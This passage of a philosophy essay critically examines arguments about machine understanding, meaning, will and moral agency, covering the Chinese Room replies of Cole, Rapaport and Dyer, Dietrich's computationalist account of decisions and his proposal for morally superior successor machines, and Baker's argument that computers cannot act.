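Rapaport accepts the logic but thinks identity is the wrong relation to ask about. The operator *implements* both speakers, as hardware implements software, and one thing can implement two others without making them identical. He would also rather call the virtual person a process. A program is a text, and a process is that program being executed, together with a record of the next instruction and the current values of its variables. The Kornese room has two such records even if there is only one program.

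These corrections help Cole, but he rejects Rapaport's further conclusion that if the process understands Chinese, so does everything that implements it, including Searle. Searle would then understand Chinese without understanding that he does. Rapaport compares him to a student who computes greatest common divisors by following the instructions for a Turing machine, without knowing what such divisors are. The comparison is doubtful because computing a divisor requires only the right steps, while people who understand a question can normally say what it was about. Searle could not say whether he had just discussed rice or railways. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is more plausibly someone other than Searle, as Cole suggests.

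Searle answered critics who looked for understanding outside the man by supposing that he memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, but he would still understand no Chinese. Dyer replies by making the man and the Chinese-speaking character as different as he can. The man believes in democracy and knows nothing about life in China, while the Chinese speaker is a communist who knows the country well. Questions in English get the man's opinions, and questions in Chinese get the communist's. Dyer then supposes that scientists find a tiny, intelligent creature in our brains, which decides how every neuron should fire by following a big book of instructions and has no idea what it is doing. Few people would conclude from this that they had never understood English.

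The example of the tiny creature is a good argument against Searle's inference, because an ignorant operator could do all the work that sustains a mind. But we know that we understand English before we hear about the creature, whereas we don't already know that the Chinese speaker understands Chinese, so Dyer has to rely on behaviour. He thinks that if he acts as if he is conscious and argues cogently that he is, others should accept it.

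Searle would probably reply to Cole that a virtual person is only a simulated one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. Dyer replies that a tornado needs air and debris, whereas thought may consist in patterns that many materials could carry. The patterns must also come about in the right way. A film of all the patterns that an intelligent program produces could replay them but could not produce new ones. Dietrich had denied that a look-up table multiplies for much the same reason. Searle would not accept that thought consists in patterns, though, and Dyer himself calls this idea a working assumption.

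Cole has therefore found a gap in Searle's inference, which needs the further premise that if anything in the room understood Chinese, the operator would. But Cole has not shown that a virtual person exists, since, as Rapaport observes, he assumes that someone in the room understands. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, found that philosophers had still said relatively little about the argument's detailed logic. Even with the gap, Searle could fall back on his general premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

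### Meaning inside a network

Rapaport rejects that premise. In *Syntactic Semantics* (Rapaport 1988), which shares its title with his chapter in the collection, he argued that understanding a language does require semantics, but a kind of semantics that is itself symbol manipulation. His standard illustration is Cassie, a program from his research group in Buffalo that reads English narratives and answers questions about them.

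Rapaport (1998), in *How minds can be computational systems*, explains what the symbols in the program Cassie mean. As Cassie reads, it builds a network of nodes that represent things and propositions. Objects or sentences outside the program cause some of these nodes, and others are concepts of those nodes. Cassie has no direct access to anything outside, so a node's meaning *for Cassie* is its place in the whole network. Cassie interprets some of its symbols by relating them to others.

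Dietrich's Lisp machine did something similar when it paired x with "6", but Rapaport requires far more structure. He describes a program that computes greatest common divisors, has stored knowledge of arithmetic and can talk about both in English. It could explain what it was doing just as a student who had recently learned the method could. Rapaport sees no reason to say that their symbols have meaning for the student but not for the program.

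Rapaport doesn't rely entirely on syntax, since he wants the system to have some input and output connections with the world as well as being rich enough. He can say that these connections cause the nodes without being part of what the nodes mean to Cassie. But then a node's place in a network may fit more than one subject, which is the difficulty that the doubled numerals raised. His best reply is that people are no better off, because we cannot step outside our own representations to compare them with things. That is true, but it shows only that we cannot check the connection from within, and our words might still mean something different without it.

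Rapaport also defends a weaker thesis than Dietrich's computationalism. He claims only that cognition is *computable*, meaning that some algorithm would give the same outputs for the same inputs. An algorithm can give the positions of the planets, although the planets arguably do not compute them, and human minds might likewise not compute their outputs. In his view, a device that did compute the cognitive functions would still think, even if we think in some other way. This makes the case for machine minds independent of how human minds work, but the case depends heavily on the assumption that computing the right functions is enough for thinking.

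Harnad had compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Dyer replied that in a language program, words lead to internal representations rather than simply to more words. The representation of a chair would include its legs and the wood it is made of, and would connect wood with splinters and splinters with skin. A program with enough of this knowledge could behave as if it remembered seeing a chair. If Harnad insists that the program needs senses, engineers could simulate a room and send the program exactly the signals that a robot's eyes and joints would have sent.

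Dyer is right that the program would then go through the same internal steps as a robot in a real room. But its word "chair" would most naturally refer to the simulated chairs. If it referred to real ones, that would probably be because the engineers had modelled the simulation on chairs they had seen.

He also thought that a typed conversation could test whether a machine's symbols were grounded. One of his questions was how much of the left side of your face you can touch with your right hand by reaching behind your neck. He believed that to answer such questions, a machine must have representations it could use to control a body or imagine one. Language models can now answer many such questions. Either they have formed these representations from text, or the questions are a weaker test than Dyer thought.

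### From minds to persons

*Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons* is about whether machines have minds, though the word "persons" may suggest a book about rights. None of the chapter titles concerns rights or moral status. The "cognitive agents" in the publisher's description are things that think, which need not be moral agents. Cole's virtual person is someone who understands Chinese.

In 1998, Rapaport moved from the question of mind to that of moral status in a reply to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord. Bringsjord expected engineers to build machines that pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human by typed conversation, but he denied that these machines would be persons. He argued that people cannot be wrong about how things seem to them. If you believe you seem to be in pain, you do seem to be in pain. But a robot's beliefs, he said, would be formulas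 in its memory, and a hardware fault could store the formula for "I seem to be in pain" when it was false.

Rapaport replies that this picture of belief is too simple. Cassie can represent a proposition and, separately, its own belief in that proposition. If a fault made it believe that it believed it was in pain, while it also believed that it was not, its software would detect the contradiction and it would have to give up one belief. He adds that a fault in someone's neurons might cause the same problem, in which case people are not infallible about such things either.

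He predicts that we will treat machines that pass the test as persons morally, and perhaps legally, as the law already does with corporations. He also holds that it would be wrong to harm them even if Searle and Bringsjord are right about what the machines lack, because we already think it wrong to harm animals, and more so the more intelligent they are.

A prediction about how people will treat machines does not show that they will be right to do so. The comparison with animals is also of limited help, because hurting a dog is wrong largely because the dog suffers, and success in conversation is poor evidence of suffering. Rapaport would need another reason to protect a machine that felt nothing. Later philosophers discussed the connection explicitly. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, began from theories on which a machine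 has genuine intentional states if its states play the right role and have the right causal links to the world.

If virtual persons had moral status, Cole's distinction would affect what counts as harming one. Someone could destroy the computer without harming the person if the process continued elsewhere, or end the person's existence by stopping the program while leaving the computer intact. But moral status would not make a virtual person responsible for its actions. A dog has moral status too, but nobody holds it morally guilty of theft when it takes food.

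## From computed decisions to machines as moral agents

We blame a thief but not a dog for stealing partly because we think the thief could weigh the reasons against it and chose to steal anyway. Dietrich's 1990 denial of willed choice is therefore a problem for his 2011 argument that machines could be more moral than people. The 2011 paper cites the 1990 paper in support of computationalism but does not mention the denial.

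### Deciding without a will

Dietrich begins with the ordinary view of a decision, using the example of whether to go on writing his paper or watch football on television. Football would be relaxing, but he owes the paper to himself, to people he has made promises to and to his profession. He concludes that these duties outweigh the relaxation. On the ordinary view, reaching this conclusion is not enough to make him act. He must also exercise his will, or he would just sit at his monitor without typing.

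A computationalist replaces that act of will with a branching function, which tests a condition and so fixes which function the system computes next:

*B*(condition) = *f*₁ if the condition is true, *f*₂ if it is false

In the example, the instruction would be "IF duties outweigh the desire for fun, THEN work on the paper, ELSE watch football." If the duties have an importance of 6 and fun has an importance of 5, the system starts on the paper without a separate act of will.

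People sometimes seem to rank fun above work and make themselves work anyway. Dietrich answers that if this procedure explains their behaviour and they work, they did not rank fun higher. This answer is informative only if we can discover the ranking without watching what they do.

Dietrich also wants to explain why some decisions are hard. The result of the test may stand, but rival goals may also interfere with it. The football goal lowers the importance of the duties whenever they are ahead, the paper goal raises it whenever they are not, and the test runs again after each change. If each change is 2, the importance of the duties goes from 6 to 4, back to 6, and so on for ever. Dietrich imagines an emergency procedure that takes over after a million or so rounds, flips a coin if it has to, and prevents the losing goal from regaining control. He suggests that from the inside all this would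 seem like agonising over a decision and then exercising one's will.

The loop as he wrote it would never end, whatever the numbers, because both branches send the system back to the test. He describes an endless loop as the worst case, so he presumably intended a way out. For example, the system could act as soon as the two sides differ by at least 3. If the football goal subtracts 2 each time and the paper goal adds 3, the importance of the duties goes 6, 4, 7, 5, 8, and at 8 he gets to work. The number of rounds would then roughly measure how hard the decision was.

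Dietrich concludes that humans "do not choose, they merely compute". What they do depends entirely on their initial state and the procedures they execute. Some philosophers told him that this was just another argument for determinism and that any argument for free will could answer it. He replied that they had missed the point, because he was trying to explain cognition, not to save a cherished idea of human agency. He thought scientists should explain cognition without a notion of will if they could. If they turned out to need one, it would become a scientific concept like the quark or DNA, and computationalism could accommodate it.

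Dietrich is right that his argument does not depend on determinism. A random step in the procedure would make the outcome unpredictable without giving the will a role. But when he says "merely", he claims more than his argument supports. He has shown at most that no extra act of will follows the weighing, and one could equally conclude that choosing *is* the weighing and branching. His later argument about word processors supports this reading, because he does not conclude from the events in the chips that there are no word processors. He also keeps using the ordinary word, soon adding that "we decide" to do some things and not others.

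### The argument for moral machines

In 2001 Dietrich published an article in the journal he edited, calling for "the better robots of our nature". The manuscript of *After the Humans are Gone* refers readers to that article for a longer evolutionary analysis of human wrongdoing, including sexism and racism. The published version, *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), cites *Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons* as one of the places where Dietrich defended computationalism. He infers from computationalism that we will eventually know which algorithms govern the human mind. Engineers could then build machines without at least some of the parts responsible for our worst behaviour.

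Dietrich holds that humans evolved to have many ordinary vices, including racism and child abuse, and that education cannot remove them. He thinks humans should let themselves die out once the better machines exist.

In 2007 he proposed making the machines good by giving them our best moral theories, which apply fairly to all beings, and a strictly scientific view of the world. He answered the objection that such machines would feel no awe, and so produce no art or science, by saying that the problems of philosophy would still astonish them, including whether the morality of an act depends on its results or on the act itself. But this reply makes his proposal harder to carry out, because engineers would have to tell a machine what to do when its moral theories conflict. Kant, for example, thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim, whereas a moralist who judges acts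 by their results would usually recommend the lie.

Four years later, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, a chapter of the collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), Dietrich relied on sympathy instead. He says children become moral by first learning that other people are genuine beings who have fears and hopes and can feel pain. The hard step, which he calls the Copernican turn, is to conclude that because others are like me and I matter, they matter too. Someone who makes this turn stops treating themselves as the centre, just as Copernicus stopped treating the Earth as the centre. Dietrich agrees with Hume, against Kant, that this takes sympathy as well as reason. People complete the turn to different degrees, and the further they go, the more moral they are.

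Dietrich expects machines to reach full moral development at once. Humans took thousands of years to work out that slavery is wrong, but he thinks the machines would know it as soon as they considered the idea. He adds that they would not kill us, because they would be our moral superiors.

Only part of this argument comes from computationalism:

| Step | Does computationalism support it? |
|---|---|
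| Humans are intelligent, partly moral machines, so such machines are possible | Yes, if "machine" means something that works by computing |
| Scientists will find the algorithms of the human mind | Partly: it implies that there are algorithms to find, but not that anyone will find them |
| Evolution built our ordinary vices into us | No, this is a claim of evolutionary psychology |
| Engineers can leave out the vices and keep the rest | No, this is an assumption about how the mind is organised |
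| A machine as intelligent as a human will be conscious | No, Dietrich infers it from the human case |
| Recognising that others matter will produce sympathy | No, this is a theory of moral psychology |

Dietrich says that moral machines must be possible "since we are such machines". Searle, who counted brains as machines, could have agreed and still denied that a computer could be moral. Dietrich needs computationalism mainly to extend the claim from human brains to computers.

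Dietrich's account of sympathy is also inconsistent, because he first describes sympathy as part of the Copernican turn and later as a result of it. If sympathy is part of the turn, engineers must supply it before a machine can make the turn. If it is a result, they need only get the machine to recognise that others matter, but Dietrich must then explain why a machine could not recognise this without feeling sympathy, as some clever and cruel people seem to. The turn also begins with the thought that I matter. Humans owe much of that conviction to evolution, so a machine without our evolutionary past might lack it.

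### What could take the place of the will

Dietrich writes of moral *machines*, and he describes morality as behaviour that takes account of others. Something that behaves well is a moral agent only if we can also judge its actions as its own. If nobody chooses those actions, something other than a will has to make them the agent's own.

The Copernican turn supplies a motive, because Dietrich says that knowing that others matter causes people to act. In the terms of his 1990 account, this means that people give weight to others' interests in the conditions they test. That would explain why a machine treats people well, but not why it deserves credit, since a thermostat also tests a condition and acts on the result, and people don't praise it for that.

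His early paper contains material for a better answer. If his duties had been lighter, the same procedure would have led him to watch television, so it responds to reasons in a way that breathing does not. He also describes goal-driven computations, in which the system builds the sequence of functions that leads to its goal. One could then say that an act is an agent's own when it comes from a procedure that responds to moral reasons and that the agent can revise when criticized. Blaming the agent would have a purpose, because it could change the weights the procedure uses next time. This standard would apply equally to people and machines. Neither wrote the procedures they started with, which came from evolution in people and from programmers in machines.

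Dietrich does not develop this answer, and many people would find it too weak. It makes blame hard to distinguish from repair, whereas we usually think that a murderer deserves blame even if blaming him will change nothing. Dietrich also talks as if people deserve blame. In 2011 he says that humans have a duty to build their successors and that, if they fail to, they will have lacked courage. But according to the 1990 paper, whether they build them depends entirely on their initial state and their procedures. He needs an account of human responsibility before he can extend it to machines.

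### Whether a machine can say "I"

In 1981 another philosopher had argued that machines cannot be agents of any kind, moral or otherwise. Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, reasoned as follows:

1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, a being must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. Machines are therefore not agents.

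To show what she means by "irreducible", Baker tells the story of J. Johnson, a New York millionaire whom kidnappers hit on the head and leave by a road in Vermont. He loses his memory and goes to work on a sheep farm, where he reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that Johnson's business has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. No belief about someone called Johnson, or about someone who fits a description, is the same as a belief he would express with "I".

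Intentions require this kind of thought. To intend to go home, Jones must think "I shall go home", not just connect going home with a man who happens to be Jones.

Baker gives several reasons for denying that machines can think this way. People who say "I have heartburn" may be wrong about the heartburn, but not about whose it is. A computer could correctly answer every question that referred to it by name, yet answer questions about "you" as if it were another computer. She also argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective, because no rules lead to it from third-person facts. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at one, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. For a computer, she says, there is no difference between scanning itself and scanning a unit that happens to be itself, just as there is none for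 a self-defrosting refrigerator.

A computationalist can accept her first two premises and challenge the third with branching functions. For example, a warehouse robot called Unit 7 might read and store the sentence "Unit 7 has a low battery" from a shared list of faults. Nothing in its program connects that name with itself, so it goes on working. At this point it is in Johnson's position. Later its own sensor falls below 10 per cent, which triggers the instruction IF the charge is low, THEN go to the charger, and it goes. Unlike the stored sentence, this internal state guides the robot's actions, and it does so without identifying the robot by any name or description. The sensor may misread the charge, but the robot does not first have to work out whose battery it is.

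This also answers the point about programming. An engineer would build the robot's perspective into the connections between its sensors and its actions, rather than have the robot infer it from third-person facts. Baker herself says that people need some first-person beliefs before they can infer others, so they cannot have acquired all of them by inference either. Her argument also assumes that a program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out in order, which is close to what Dietrich called computerism. And an example of a computer that misuses "I" does not show that every computer would misuse it.

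Baker could object that Unit 7 acts on its own condition without thinking "I shall recharge". She denied full agency even to dogs and chimpanzees, because she thought they could not entertain propositions. Answering her therefore requires a machine that represents itself and its plans, and uses that representation to guide its actions. Rapaport's Cassie, which could represent its own beliefs, partly met this requirement. Baker cannot object merely that such a machine would feel nothing, because she accepted, for the sake of argument, that any internal state with the right content counts as a thought. On those terms, her third premise may have been true of the computers of 1981, but she has not shown that it holds for every machine. A chatbot's use of the word "I" does not settle the matter either way. As Baker says, a machine that produces the word "pain" has not shown that it has feelings.

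The denial of willed choice is no obstacle here either. Baker allows for determinism and requires only that agents not think of their future as fixed *regardless* of what they intend. Dietrich can meet this condition, because whether he works on his paper depends on the result of his weighing.

### Consciousness "for free"

Dietrich's 2011 argument depends on machines being conscious, because he thinks of sympathy as something felt. He admits that we have no idea what produces consciousness, but he reasons that since humans are conscious machines with human-level intelligence, consciousness comes "for free" with such intelligence. He thinks it "virtually certain" that any machine with human-level intelligence would be conscious, and almost certain that a robot cockroach would be too.

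In 1990 he wrote that being a computer would probably be like being "an intelligent rock". The two remarks do not strictly conflict. In 1990 he meant the computers of the time, which he considered less intelligent than snails in almost every way people care about, and in 2011 he was discussing machines as intelligent as humans. But he gives no reason why greater intelligence should bring consciousness.

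If humans are machines, then a conscious, intelligent machine is possible, but it does not follow that every equally intelligent machine is conscious. People who do long division often get bored, while a calculator can get the same answers without boredom. Dietrich weakens his inference further by allowing that dualism may be true, citing the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers did argue that a system with exactly the same functional organisation as a conscious person would have the same experiences. But a machine can match human intelligence without copying that organisation, so even if Chalmers is right, an equally intelligent machine need not be conscious.

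Dietrich later took a more cautious position. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) reject any claim, made before the evidence is in, that AI systems must be conscious or cannot be. They also argue that building a machine with a human-like psychology would be deeply immoral, because the machine could suffer and would probably fear death. Curiosity, they say, is no better a reason to build one than boredom is to have a child. They cite Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, in which artificial people who are more moral than humans kill themselves out of despair. The risk of suffering also counts against the 2011 proposal, since a machine that felt sympathy for everyone would have many reasons to be unhappy. In a note, Dietrich and his colleagues still allow that future AI systems might be our moral superiors, and perhaps suitable replacements for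 us.

If consciousness is not guaranteed, it matters whether a moral agent needs it. Dietrich's 2007 proposal suggests that it might not. He expected the machines to be conscious too, but he wanted to make them good through moral theories, and a machine could apply a theory without feeling anything. A judge who feels nothing for either side may still decide a case for the right reasons, and we hold the judge responsible for the verdict, which is a reason to accept such a machine as a moral agent. But a judge knows from experience what pain and loss are like, and can feel remorse for a bad decision. A machine that had never felt anything would have to learn that pain matters entirely from what others said or did about it, though it might still act on that knowledge more reliably than most people do.

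Dietrich and colleagues allow for such a machine. They want AI systems to be good members of mixed teams, able to understand what others know and to care about their goals. They treat caring largely as a capacity shown in what a system does, and they do not require consciousness for it. A reviewer pointed out that a search-and-rescue dog already has enough of these abilities to work with people. Caring is therefore not enough for moral responsibility, since a dog that takes food is not morally responsible for doing so. The dog lacks the ability to consider whether it *should* do something and to answer for it afterwards. If these abilities can work without feeling, a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious, and it would not follow that it had interests for us to protect.

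### Leaving out the bad parts

Dietrich's plan also depends on removing human vices without damaging the virtues. Computationalism breaks the mind into simpler functions, but engineers may not be able to simply delete the bad ones, because one function can have both good and bad results. For example, Dietrich's calculator answers "1 2 3 4 +" with 7. Someone who disliked that answer could not remove a part responsible for it alone, because the same stack gives 10 when the user types the sum properly.

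His own account of racism has this problem. He says selection between groups favored cooperation within the group and hostility to outsiders. If one mechanism produces both loyalty and hostility, removing it would remove the loyalty too. Engineers might be able to extend the loyalty to everyone instead, which is roughly what the Copernican turn does, but they would be changing an evolved mechanism rather than leaving it out.

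In 2011 Dietrich thought human-level artificial intelligence was many decades or even centuries away, and observed that nobody could yet duplicate a cockroach. Progress since then has been much faster than that forecast implied. He expected scientists to discover the mind's algorithms and then write a better version of them, but developers instead train today's models on huge amounts of data, without a theory of the human mind to copy. Dietrich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that we do not know how human intelligence works, either as a set of algorithms or in the brain, and that the success of deep learning does not explain it.

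Developers therefore have no list of human algorithms from which they could remove the bad ones. They can still train a model to behave better without knowing which of its parts produced the bad behaviour, so making a more moral machine does not depend on Dietrich's method. But he expected machines to be better than us mainly because they would lack our evolutionary past. A model trained on human writing has no ancestors who fought rival groups, but it learns from what people with such ancestors wrote about one another.
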